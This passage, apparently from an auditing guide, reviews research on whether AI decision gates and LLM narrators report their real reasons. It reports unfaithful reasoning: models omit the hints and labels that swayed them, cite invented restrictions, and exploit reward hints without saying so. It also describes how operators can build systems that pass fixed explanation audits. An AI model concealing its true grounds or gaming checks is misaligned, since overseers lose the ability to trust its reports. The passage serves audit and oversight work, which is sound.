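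Researchers have since proposed defenses. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeats the attack by Slack and colleagues and introduces a measure that always rated the correct explanations above the manipulated ones in that test. In the *ExpProof* (2025) scheme, the operator publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights, which keeps them secret but prevents the operator from replacing them later. Each decision then comes with a proof that the declared version of LIME produced the explanation from that model. This stops the operator from inventing explanations, but the operator could still commit to a model like those Slack and colleagues built, and the proof would then certify a correctly computed but misleading explanation.

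Other replies are more pessimistic about auditors who see only a system's outputs. According to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), researchers proved in 2022 that fairwashing remains possible even when all predictions are public, as long as the auditor relies on explanations instead of inspecting the model. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies auditors who receive a random sample of decisions with an explanation for each. Each explanation describes the model only in a small region around one case, so checking it requires several cases from that region. With many input features, the regions can become so small that the auditor would need an impractical number of cases. An auditor who has only the gate's log faces the same problem. Permission to submit altered payments helps, because the auditor can then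 create the neighboring cases.

Even detailed knowledge of the procedure may not expose selective reporting. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, give the example of a loan applicant with five possible explanations. Under a rule that favors the fewest changes, the best explanation involves the applicant's gender. If the lender switches afterwards to the smallest overall distance, an equally standard rule, the best explanation involves a slightly higher income, a permanent job and being a year older, by a small margin (1.025 against 1.044). In their experiments, the ordinary variation among valid explanations was often larger than the effect of cherry-picking, so they could not separate the two statistically. They recommend fixed, reproducible procedures over attempts to detect the manipulation later.

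If the test is fixed in advance, however, an operator can build the system to pass it. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports a procedure that raised the comprehensiveness score of LIME's explanations from 0.16 to 0.66 on a set of medical trial reports, without changing the model's accuracy. The score for randomly chosen words rose from 0.05 to 0.65. Comprehensiveness is measured on cases with pieces removed, and a model can learn to treat such cases differently. Auditors of a live gate should therefore prefer altered cases that could pass for ordinary ones.

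### Choosing the claim for each reader

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) points out that principal reasons justify a decision, while counterfactual explanations tell someone how to get a different result. Some readers of a gate's decisions need the first and others the second, and a single sentence will rarely satisfy all of them.

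Barocas and colleagues also warn that people often cannot change one factor in isolation. Someone who raises their income by changing jobs also resets their length of employment. The purchasing agent has a similar problem if it has to wait for staff to arrive to get a purchase order. By then it is morning and the payment scores 30. The agent will probably credit the purchase order, although the change of hour would have been enough.

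The table gives the claim to test for each reader of the 23:00 denial. An operator should settle these choices before the gate issues any verdicts.

| Reader and purpose | Claim to test | Result for the $3,200 payment |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, to find an acceptable way to pay | The verdict would have differed without the factor, and the agent can change it | Late hour: 45 points in the morning |
| User, to decide whether to adjust a rule | The verdict would have differed under the new rule | A higher limit on amounts changes nothing |
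| Human reviewer, to decide where to look first | The factor carried the largest share | New payee: 30 of 65 points |
| Auditor, to find improper grounds | The gate counted the factor, even if other grounds were enough | Payee, hour and purchase order all counted |
| Auditor, to decide whether the stated reasons support the denial | The stated reasons are enough together | They are not: 15 points, when denial takes 50 |
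| Supplier, to correct a wrong record | The verdict would have differed with the correct entry, alone or with other corrections | Payee record: 35 points once corrected |

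## Checking the text against the record and the written policy

Once an auditor has decided what a stated reason claims, they can check much of it against documents alone: the record of the proposed action, any points or attribution the narrator received, the written policy and the log of past verdicts. This check should come first because it takes little effort and does not require running the gate again.

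In the purchasing example, one check against the written policy is enough to find a problem. The narrator called $3,200 "an unusually large amount", but the policy adds points only above $5,000. If the operator replies that "unusually" meant compared with the company's other payments, the accounts will show whether $3,200 was unusually large.

Reading an explanation carefully is a poor substitute for comparing it with its source item by item. Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, asked experts and lay people to rate explanations with the source information in front of them. The experts rated explanations from a language model as less accurate than those from fixed templates, while the lay people rated them as more accurate. Even the three most consistent raters in each group barely agreed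 on accuracy, scoring 0.018 for experts and 0.036 for lay people on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Comparing a narrative with its attribution

Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, automated the comparison for narrators that work from an attribution. They gave each narrator a table of the four factors with the largest SHAP values, along with each factor's actual value and its average. The narrator explained the prediction in about ten sentences, which listed the factors in order of importance and suggested why each one mattered.

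A second language model, the extractor, then read the narrative without seeing the attribution. For each factor, it listed the rank, the direction (for or against the outcome), the value if the narrative gave an exact one, and the suggested explanation. Ordinary software compared the rank, direction and value with the table.

For the purchasing narrative, the extractor would probably list the amount first and the missing purchase order second, both counting towards denial. In the gate's scoring, the missing purchase order ranks third and the amount gets no points.

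This method scores only the factors that a narrative mentions, so a narrative that accurately reports one minor factor could score well. *NEURON* (2026), a system for explaining clinical predictions, also measures the share of total attribution that a narrative covers, which was 94.2% for its own narratives. By the same measure, the purchasing narrative covers 15 of 65 points, or 23%.

A narrative can also cite a factor that the model never used. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), the prediction model had no access to protected attributes, so any mention of one in a narrative had to come from the narrator. An auditor can run the same check on a gate by listing its input fields and searching the narratives for factors that aren't on the list.

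### How often narrators get the table wrong

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested four language models on 60 predictions about football awards, credit risk and exam results. They also wrote 60 narratives themselves.

| Who wrote the narratives | Correct rank | Correct direction | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, detailed instructions | 82–93% | 96–99% | 96–99% |
| Language models, brief instructions | 64–80% | 77–92% | 94–97% |
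| The researchers | 94–97% | 97–98% | 93–95% |

The rank figures look worse than they are, because swapping two factors counts as two errors. Some errors are just wording too vague to show a rank or direction. Still, the narrator's instructions made a large difference, so an auditor should ask to see them.

The extractor did well in a small trial. When Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues scrambled the SHAP values before passing them to the narrator, the extractor flagged all 60 resulting narratives. It also flagged eight of the 60 narratives written by the researchers. Seven of those eight contained mistakes or ambiguities, leaving one false alarm among 53 correct narratives. But a scrambled table tends to produce several errors in one text, and catching any of them counted as success. The trial therefore provides little evidence of how often an extractor misses a single error in an otherwise accurate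 narrative.

The most worrying result came from tables with every direction reversed, so that scoring goals appeared to reduce a football team's chance of an award. Judging by their normal error rate, narrators that reported these tables as given would have matched the original directions about 4% of the time. They matched them between 15% and 31% of the time, depending on the model, apparently because they changed implausible entries back to match common sense.

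Implausible entries in an attribution are often the important ones for an auditor. Suppose a trained payment gate has learned to count an attached purchase order against a payment, perhaps because past fraudsters attached forged ones. The attribution would show this rule, but a narrator might reverse it and report that a missing order raised the risk. Auditors should therefore start by checking the narratives for the verdicts with the strangest attributions.

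He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, used the extractor to correct narratives as well as to grade them. They deliberately started with the worst of four sets of narratives, which contained 100 narratives covering five datasets. Among the 400 factors in these narratives, the extractor found about 40 wrong ranks, 17 wrong directions and 4 wrong values, which affected about 30 narratives. An operator could accurately report that 96% of directions and 99% of values were correct even though nearly a third of its narratives contained a mistake, so the auditor should ask what share of narratives have no errors.

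In the most successful version with a single model, software told the narrator which factor was wrong and whether the error was in its rank, direction or value. After two revisions, the extractor flagged only three narratives. When five different models voted on each narrative's content, the extractor flagged one.

These results have two limitations. He and Martens checked for false alarms but not for errors the extractor had missed, because the 2024 trial had found none. A narrator that revises its text until it passes an extractor may also be learning to pass that particular extractor, so an auditor should use a different one from the operator's.

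Ambiguous wording limits the method more than the number of revisions does. When He and Martens allowed up to nine revisions, the five models they tested still had 27 flagged narratives in total. In 23 of these, the extractor had misread a text that was arguably correct, often because words such as "slightly" and "minor" did not make clear which factor mattered more. Voting helped only partly, since the majority was still wrong in 18 cases, and in eight of those at most one of the five models had read the text correctly. A person should check each flagged narrative, but even these false alarms are useful because an agent or supplier may misread the same words.

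In one version of their system, He and Martens added a second critic to suggest ways to improve the text's flow, and its suggestions made the narratives less accurate. For example, it advised grouping the favorable factors together, which put them in the wrong order of importance. With this critic, 28 narratives were still flagged after two revisions. If an operator polishes its narratives, the auditor has to check the polished text.

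The share of correct ranks in the initial narratives also fell with longer lists, from 85–91% with four factors to 66–78% with eight, depending on which model did the extraction.

Some parts of a narrative can't be checked against the table. If a narrator writes that a new payee raised the score "because fraudsters often use new accounts", the points can show that the new payee counted but not why the rule exists. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to catch bad explanations with perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a language model finds a text. Perplexity rose for 42 out of 47 isolated sentences that they had altered to sound unreasonable. It did not rise consistently for explanations taken from the narratives with reversed directions, probably because the narrators had made even false claims sound sensible. Perplexity was also uninformative in a study by He and Martens.

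Comparing a narrative with one written by an expert is no better. Reversing the directions and the order of importance in a narrative lowered a standard similarity score of roughly 0.92 by only about 0.01 or less, because the texts still discussed the same subjects.

### How errors in the attribution and the text combine

All these figures measure whether a text matches the attribution, and both research teams assume that the attribution is right. Suppose the attribution identifies the correct factors for 85% of verdicts, and the narrator reports it correctly in 95% of cases. If the errors are independent, both steps are right in 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.8075 of cases, or about 81%. An operator that published only the 95% figure would overstate the accuracy of its narratives by about 14 percentage points.

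| Attribution correct | Text matches attribution | Both correct |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 70%, as in He and Martens's initial set | 60% |
| 85% | 95% | 81% |
| 85% | 97%, as after their revisions | 82% |
| 85% | 100% | 85% |
| 95% | 95% | 90% |

The attribution percentages are invented, but they show where extra effort would help most. If the attribution is right 85% of the time, a perfect narrator raises overall accuracy only from 81% to 85%. Improving the attribution to 95% instead, with the narrator unchanged, raises it to 90%.

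The errors may not be independent, since narrators seem to make more mistakes when an attribution looks implausible. If attribution is right 85% of the time and reporting 95%, the share of cases where both are right ranges from 80%, if the two kinds of error never occur together, to 85%, if every reporting error happens where the attribution was already wrong. A narrator might occasionally "correct" a wrong attribution and give the right reason by luck, but this would hardly change the total, since with independent errors both steps go wrong in less than 1% of cases.

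The purchasing gate avoids the problem because it adds up points, and its record of them is an exact attribution. An auditor can tell whether the gate counted each factor just by comparing the text with that record, provided the gate's own code wrote the record. A gate that relies on a language model usually has no attribution, so the auditor has to start with the written policy.

### Comparing the reasons with the written policy

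RGDT-Bench, a benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, offers a systematic way to do this. It contains 452 cases about benefit and other policies, contracts, administrative rules and basketball transactions. Some cases appear in several versions with different amounts of surrounding text, so there are 904 prompts. Six models each answered every prompt 16 times, giving 86,784 responses.

Each case has a hidden reference that lists the conditions the decision depends on, the rules and evidence that support each condition, and how the conditions combine. A language model extracted the claims from each response without seeing the reference, and ordinary software then ran five checks.

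| Check | What it requires | "An unusually large amount and a missing purchase order" |
|---|---|---|
| Rule use | Each judgment rests on the rule that governs it | Fails: the amount rule starts at $5,000 |
| Condition | The text judges every required condition, and judges it correctly | Fails: it omits the payee and the hour and misjudges the amount |
| Evidence | The facts of the case support each judgment | Fails for the amount, passes for the purchase order |
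| Aggregation | The text combines the conditions as the policy prescribes | Fails: it gives no total and no threshold |
| Outcome | The decision is correct | Passes: 65 points means denial |

A response has complete grounds only if it passes all five. In the earlier example of the waived deadline, both responses pass the outcome check, but the one that overlooks the waiver fails on its grounds.

On average, 40.2% of correct decisions had incomplete grounds. The larger Qwen model did best and the smaller DeepSeek model did worst. Of the correct decisions with incomplete grounds, 44.5% failed the check on rule use, 41.6% failed on aggregation, 33.9% on evidence and 32.3% on conditions. More than a third failed at least two of these checks.

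The standard behind the 40.2% figure is strict, so not every explanation it counts is bad. In one contract case, the decision had to be negative if the contract contradicted any of three conditions. The model judged all three correctly and concluded that the answer was negative because the contract contradicted one. This logic was sound, but the response failed the aggregation check because its conclusion left out the other two conditions. Without that check, 35.7% of correct decisions still have incomplete grounds. The automatic labels also seem too harsh. In a sample of 360 responses, they marked as complete only 78.5% of those that human reviewers considered complete.

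An auditor has to decide how strict to be before using such a standard. If one absolute prohibition is enough to block an action, the agent may only need a text that names it, and listing every other rule would only make the text longer. But a missed exception is serious under any standard, because the omission would produce the wrong verdict in a slightly different case.

Auditors may want to use a language model to judge whether the reasons are complete. Zhao and colleagues tested 17 existing evaluators: 14 language models acting as judges and three models trained to score responses. They measured how often an evaluator scored a complete response higher than an incomplete one, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

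| Evaluator | All responses | Correct decisions only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, best on all responses | 70.19% | 53.44% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, best on correct decisions | 68.49% | 57.69% |
| Model trained on the benchmark's labels | 79.93% | 69.24% |

Much of the evaluators' apparent skill came from detecting wrong decisions. When every decision was correct, even the best evaluator did little better than guessing. Llama-3.1-70B accepted 98% of the complete responses but detected only 11% of the incomplete ones.

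Part of this failure comes from the instructions, which let the judges overlook harmless omissions that the benchmark counted. A judge given the exact list of required grounds might do much better, and so might models released since the test. Special training helped, but at the threshold Zhao and colleagues used, the trained model still detected only about a third of the incomplete responses to correct decisions.

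Auditors would do better to copy the procedure that produced the labels. An auditor can sample verdicts and list the grounds the policy requires for each before reading the narratives. A language model can then extract the claims from the narratives, and software or a person can compare them with the listed grounds. The sample should include plenty of cases where the relevant clause was buried in a long document, because longer excerpts in the benchmark lowered the share of complete responses by 6.7 percentage points on average. Adding a few misleading passages made almost no difference.

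RGDT-Bench measures completeness, not what caused the decision. Passing its checks is weakest as evidence that the stated reasons reflect the deciding rule when the narrator had the policy and the verdict but no information about how the gate decided.

A text can also fail to match the policy because it accurately reports a software fault, such as the one that denied every payee with an apostrophe in its name. The operator should then repair the gate. If it instead adjusts the narrator until every text agrees with the policy, it will replace an accurate report with a rationalization that hides the fault.

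### Looking across many verdicts

Some problems show up only when an auditor compares many narratives. Extracting the factors from each one and checking whether they change with the facts is more useful than looking for repeated wording, which is easier to spot but proves little. A rule engine that blocks 400 payments under one rule should give the same reason every time, and a language model can reword one empty reason for each decision.

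Audits of the Digital Services Act database compare totals, which can miss a reason that has nothing to do with the case. In this invented log of 1,000 denials, 700 payments lacked a purchase order, and the narrator gave a missing order as a reason 700 times. Those totals would match even if the narrator had given that reason for the wrong payments.

| Purchase order | Denials | Text cites a missing order | Share |
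|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | 700 | 490 | 70% |
| Attached | 300 | 210 | 70% |

The narrator cites a missing order equally often whether or not one is attached, even though the totals match exactly. At least 210 of the statements are false, and the other 490 appear to be correct only by chance. If the stated reason depended on the facts, the share in the second row would be close to zero.

An auditor can also group the cases that the gate should treat alike. The purchasing gate's four factors can occur in 16 combinations, only seven of which reach 50 points. Every denial under the policy therefore belongs to one of seven groups, and the points are identical within each group. If the narrator names the payee for some payments in a group and the amount for others, it is not choosing reasons consistently, and the auditor can look up which statements are false.

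This works less well for a model with many inputs, because few cases are alike. The limit that Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg found for auditors applies equally to users who pool the decisions and explanations they receive.

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* points out that a narrator might reverse surprising factors more often for some social groups than for others. Two equally accurate narratives may also differ in tone, one encouraging and the other discouraging. An average error rate would hide both problems, so an auditor of the purchasing gate could calculate the rate separately for domestic and foreign suppliers.

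Finally, software can look up everything the narratives cite. It can search for each rule in the version of the policy in force on the date of the verdict, and for each email, ticket or invoice in the case record. A missing source is a serious defect, whoever wrote the text. Mach (2026), in *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*, reports that Canada's Federal Court found that a citation to a missing source undermined a decision to remove a man's refugee status.

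A cited rule may exist but not support the claim. The evidence check in RGDT-Bench requires that the cited material support the judgment. An auditor can use software to check that every source exists, then read a sample of the cited passages to see whether they support the claims.

### A false reason that passes every check

A text that passes these checks has no detected factual errors, gives grounds that support the verdict under the policy, and is consistent with the other verdicts in the log. This is useful to know, especially for a supplier who needs to correct a record, but it does not show that those grounds produced the verdict.

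Suppose again that the purchasing gate gives its 30 points to payees with foreign names, but the written policy and the labels in the log call this factor "new payee". The gate denies a night-time payment to a new supplier with a foreign name and no purchase order. The narrator correctly adds 30, 20 and 15 points and cites the new payee, the late hour and the missing order. The text matches the payment record, the logged points and the policy.

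*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares a remote service that explains its decisions to a nightclub bouncer who gives a false excuse for turning someone away. The paper proves that a user who receives a single explanation cannot rule out a lie, because the service can construct one that hides a discriminatory factor. The auditor's best chance of catching a lie is to find other cases where the real rule and the written policy disagree.

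| Night-time payment of $3,200 without a purchase order | Points under the policy | Points from the gate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| New payee, foreign name | 65 | 65 | Deny, as the policy requires |
| Known payee, foreign name | 35 | 65 | Deny, against the policy |
| New payee, domestic name | 65 | 35 | Allow, against the policy |
| Known payee, domestic name | 35 | 35 | Allow, as the policy requires |

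A payment in the second row would reveal the gate, because the narrator would have to describe a known payee as new or give reasons that do not add up to 50 points. A payment in the third row would also reveal it, but only if the auditor samples allowed payments as well, and those may have no narrative.

If the log contains only established suppliers with domestic names and new suppliers with foreign names, the written policy and the real rule lead to the same verdict every time, so the auditor cannot tell them apart by comparing documents. The auditor would have to submit a new payment to the gate, such as one to a new payee with a domestic name, and see whether it goes through.

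## What experiments show about reasons given by language models

An auditor can submit a new payment to test whether the gate behaves as its text suggests. Researchers have run many similar experiments on language models. They usually add a cue, a detail that should not affect the answer, and check whether the answer changes and whether the model's explanation mentions the cue. If the cue changes the answer and the explanation leaves it out, the explanation is at best incomplete.

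### Hints in exam questions

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues introduced a test of whether a model's stated reasoning mentions what influenced its answer, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. They added biases to questions, for instance by attributing one answer to an expert. The models followed the biases and gave reasoning that did not mention them. In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* extended the test to models trained to reason at length before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in 25% of the cases where it had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The reasoning that left the hint out was longer than the reasoning that mentioned it, so longer reasoning is not a sign that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

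Young then ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs. Among those runs, the rate at which models mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did, so a rate measured on one model is a poor guide to another. When the hint was a user's suggested answer, the models mentioned it 53.9% of the time. This kind of hint is probably the most relevant to gates, which often read messages from a user who wants the action to go ahead.

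The rates also depend on the method of counting. Three ways of classifying the same runs gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Young's keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the private reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. Mentioning the hint does not prove that the model gave it as its reason. But the gap is large, so an operator that keeps only a gate's final rationale may be discarding the better record.

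Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) object in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that planted hints sway the strongest models less and less, which leaves fewer cases in which to measure faithfulness. The models' growing resistance to hints is good for their verdicts, but it doesn't show that their explanations have improved. Attackers will also keep looking for cues that still work.

### Judges swayed by labels

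A model answering exam questions is solving a problem, whereas a gate judges someone else's output. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as judges. Each judge read two texts, picked the better one and gave a brief reason. The texts were 100 pairs of factual answers from a question-and-answer forum and 100 pairs of creative texts.

Researchers added invented labels after each pair of texts, for example that the first was from 2025 and the second from 1950. They then swapped the labels and ran the pair again. The texts did not change, so a judge that ignored the labels would have picked the same text both times.

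The table gives the results for creative writing. The shift is the difference, in percentage points, between how often the judge picked the first text with one label and how often it picked that text with the other. The percentage after it is the share of reasons that mentioned the label.

| Judge | New or old | Educated or uneducated author | Human or AI author |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16, 0% | 8, 1.5% | 16, 0% |
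| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9, 1% | 19, 3% | 7, 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31, 0% | 35, 6.5% | 45, 1.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29, 5% | 74, 13% | 25, 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71, 0% | 65, 1.5% | 25, 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14, 0% | 46, 5.5% | 11, 0% |

Swapping the dates changed at least 71 of Claude 3 Haiku's 100 verdicts. The number could be higher, because any changes in the opposite direction would have reduced this figure. None of the reasons the model gave mentioned a date.

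For the factual answers, Gemma 3 mentioned the date in 46% of its reasons and Qwen3 in 57%, but their verdicts still shifted by 37 and 32 points. One could defend these verdicts because an answer from 1950 may well be out of date, but only when the reason mentions the date. The other four judges never mentioned it, although at least three of them also favored the newer answer.

A reason can also mention a label that had little or no effect on the verdict. On the factual answers, 46% of Qwen3's reasons and 25% of Gemma 3's mentioned the author's ethnicity, but swapping the ethnicity labels shifted their verdicts by only 3 points and 0 points, respectively. Swapping gender labels caused small, inconsistent shifts, and no reason mentioned gender, so leaving it out was accurate. An auditor who counted how often Qwen3's reasons mentioned each label would have flagged ethnicity and missed the author's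 age, which was never mentioned but shifted Qwen3's verdicts by 17 points.

All six models belong to an older generation, and choosing the better of two stories is a less strictly defined task than applying a payment policy. The instructions also asked for the choice first, then a brief reason. The experiment's warning therefore applies most strongly to gates that decide and then explain, and the results provide little evidence about a current model that reasons privately before deciding.

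### Reasons for a risk score

*Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the bank BNY, tested newer models on a task closer to a gate's. The researchers wrote 100 artificial prompts, each with an ordinary request and three or four risky passages, such as profanity or an attempt to extract data. A model scored each prompt's risk from 1 to 5 and named the three kinds of passage that had influenced the score most. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort.

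The researchers checked the answers by deleting one passage at a time and recording how often the score changed. They also kept only one passage at a time and recorded how often the score stayed the same. These are versions of the tests for whether the verdict depended on a factor and whether the factor was enough for it, respectively.

Models' rankings of their reasons agreed only moderately with either measure, with average correlations of 0.43 and 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement. In 25.8% of responses, deleting a passage the model had not named changed the score more often than deleting the weakest passage it had named. The equivalent figure for keeping passages was 8.9%.

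The error rate may be higher for a payment gate that reads a contract, an email thread and a supplier record. A model that names three passages out of four can leave out only one, which keeps the error rate down even if it chooses carelessly. The same models also recommended financial advisors based on 18 details about a client. By both measures, they passed over a more influential detail in about 58% of those responses. The payment gate's task is more like this second one.

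Jailbreak attempts, meaning attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, also appeared in the models' stated reasons more often than any other risk, but harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more effect on the scores. A safety team using a dashboard that counted the stated reasons would have focused on the wrong problem.

### Rules that do not exist

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the models' chains of thought can include language that does not reflect the policy they were asked to interpret, but it does not report how often this happens. OpenAI did not train the chains of thought directly, because it considers them critical to understanding how the models classify content, and it says this lack of restriction is why they can include such language.

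An auditor can tell that a cited clause is invented by searching the policy for it. But the clause may still have influenced the verdict. The stated reason would then be a faithful account of a bad decision, and an operator that filtered out such passages would hide the cause.

In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) measured a similar failure in agents. Singh gave four models tools that silently returned empty or broken data and recorded how the models explained the result to the user. With neutral instructions, only one of 396 responses blamed a policy or another restriction, while 56.6% treated the empty data as a real result. When Singh added a standard sentence about protecting privacy and security, 15 of 380 responses cited a restriction that did not exist. Nine of the 15 concerned medical records.

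A rate of 4% is low, and the models were old, from the GPT-4o and Llama 3 families. But a gate's instructions are mostly safety language. If its classifier fails and sends the narrator an empty result, a narrator with those instructions could easily report a policy violation.

### Explaining a rule that another system applied

A model can explain a decision more easily if it is given the rules that decided the case. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) gave 20 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, a request, the policy and a denial by an exact rule system, and asked for a short explanation. The policies covered software permissions and US benefits.

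Depending on the model, 74% to 97% of explanations named a rule that applied. The common failure was to leave out other rules that would also have led to a denial. In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above $100,000 and also owned a suitable home, either of which made them ineligible. Gemma 4 12B's explanation mentioned only the assets, so a family that spent down its savings in response would have been denied again.

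Arunkumar therefore measured how often changing the facts an explanation cited could reverse the decision. For denials with several reasons, the rate ranged from 23% to 99%. The frontier models' rates were at least 92%, but averaged 84% when four or more independent reasons applied. In a case like the invented $6,000 payment, which scored 90 points on all four factors, a narrator is likely to leave something out.

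Removing the policy lowered the rate much more. For Gemma 4 31B, the strongest open model in the test, it fell from 97% to 58% overall and from 100% to 15% on public housing. This is direct evidence that even a capable model cannot make up for missing information about the rule.

Other models rarely detect such gaps unless someone asks the right question. Three model judges rated 84% to 89% of the explanations as correct or nearly so. When Arunkumar asked whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna separated useful explanations from useless ones almost perfectly. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C²-Faith*, found the same leniency toward written reasoning. After they removed 70% of the middle steps from mathematical solutions, three model judges still scored the remainder at about 3 out of 4 for completeness.

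### Evidence that models can report their grounds

A model can follow a hint or a date label without writing anything about it, but Emmons and colleagues (2025) found that written reasoning is more reliable when a model cannot do the task without it. If later steps depend on what the model wrote earlier, it is harder to leave out the step that mattered. Tracing a payee through several ownership records might well require written steps, while adding up four numbers for the purchasing gate is probably too easy to require them.

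Mayne and colleagues make the broadest case in the models' favor. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and asked other models to predict the answer for a patient who differed in one or two details. The predictors tried this with and without the first model's explanation. The measure is

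gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain from an explanation is the share of an observer's errors that it removes. If an observer is right 75% of the time without the explanation and 82% with it, the gain is 0.07 / 0.25, or 28%. Explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains between 11% and 36.5%.

The researchers also replaced each model's explanations with ones from other models that had given the same answer, and the gains fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have information about themselves that other models lack. That seems right, but another model's explanation still provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. Most of the benefit came from a good general account of how such cases are decided, which a writer with no access to the cause of the verdict could also produce.

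Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. In one driving dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved, though an auditor relying on the stated principle would have predicted that the car would continue.

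In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment in which they knew the true grounds for the models' choices. According to the summary in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), they drew random weights for five attributes and trained models on 5,000 example choices that followed those weights. The weights never appeared in the training data. The researchers then asked each model, in a separate conversation, how heavily it weighed each attribute.

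| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between reported and actual weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After training on accurate reports, in new domains | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Weights the models already had, before that training | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same, after that training | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Models without the training could not guess the weights (correlations of 0.10 and −0.01), so common sense does not explain the result. The reports were still far from exact, since a correlation of 0.54 accounts for less than a third of the variation in the weights, and 0.75 for a little over half.

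*Can LLMs Introspect?* objects, and Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge, that the training may have taught each model a fact about itself, such as "I care most about price", which it later recalled without observing any decision. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) partly answer this objection in a follow-up, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They found that long training on decisions alone could produce accurate reports, and that the models with accurate reports used more similar internal computations for deciding and reporting.

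An auditor could rely on the recalled fact as long as it matched the weights in use. The harder problem is that both studies concern general preferences. A gate might correctly report that it usually gives the most weight to whether a payee is new, yet have denied a particular payment because of an odd phrase in the invoice.

Evidence on models' self-knowledge more generally is mixed. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that predicted its own behavior better than a second model trained on records of that behavior did. It also describes models whose statements about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

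### Why a stated reason can miss the cause

One explanation is that the model reaches its verdict before it writes its reasons. Some screening models are designed to work this way. YuFeng-XGuard makes a risk decision about content and then writes an explanation, and the tests in *DARWIN* (2026) used the decision without generating the explanation. In *RealGuard* (2026), the decision took an average of 1.34 tokens, or word fragments, and the explanation another 235.

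The same thing may happen when the reasoning comes first. In *Project Ariadne* (2026), an agent had to start from the premise that people do not cause climate change, yet its final answer was almost identical to its original one. The paper concludes that the reasoning was a justification added to an answer the model already had. This is only one case, and keeping the answer would be good reasoning if the agent openly rejected the false premise.

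A model's written reasoning can affect its output. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted a thought in a model's private reasoning that led it to leave an item out of a list, then asked why the item was missing. The planted thoughts affected the lists, but the models did not report them. A gate could likewise reach a verdict through its written reasoning and then log a different explanation.

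A second explanation is how models are trained. People who rate a model's answers see the text but not what produced it, so a convincing reason can earn as much reward as a true one. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives models' tendency to please the reader as one reason to doubt their self-explanations. Rewarding only the final result does not solve the problem. Young reports that in Anthropic's experiments, when this kind of training led models to exploit hints for a higher score, the models mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

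Another possibility is that the model has no access to the cause of its verdict. It would then explain the verdict much as an outsider would, by naming whatever usually matters in such cases, as people did in the stockings experiment. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) gives a medical example. The patient's mental status on arrival affected an older Claude model's answers more than three times as much as any other detail, but the model's explanations never mentioned it. They always cited vital signs, which any doctor would consider relevant.

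These explanations can all be true of the same gate, but they suggest different fixes. Asking for the reasoning before the verdict could help if the model otherwise settles on a verdict too early. It would do little for a model that cannot detect what influenced it. The results of Plunkett and colleagues suggest that special training might help such a model.

### When a gate's reasons deserve more trust

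Definite criteria seem to reduce hidden influences. Marioriyad and colleagues found an average shift of about 18 points on factual answers and 23 on creative writing, while mentions of the labels fell from 10% on factual answers to 2% on creative writing. A rule about amounts above $5,000 should therefore leave less room for hidden influences than an instruction to block "suspicious" payments. The comparison between factual and creative texts is rough, because they differed in other ways too.

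Evidence is mixed on whether more reasoning effort improves the reasons a model gives. When GPT-5.4 scored risk without reasoning, 25% of its responses left out a passage that, on its own, did more to reproduce the score than one they cited. At high effort, only 3% did. More effort did not consistently improve the model's ranking of its reasons. Mayne and colleagues also found limited benefit from stronger reasoning in their own tests.

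| Condition | Trust in the stated reasons | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The policy sets definite criteria | More | Tested on judges, older models |
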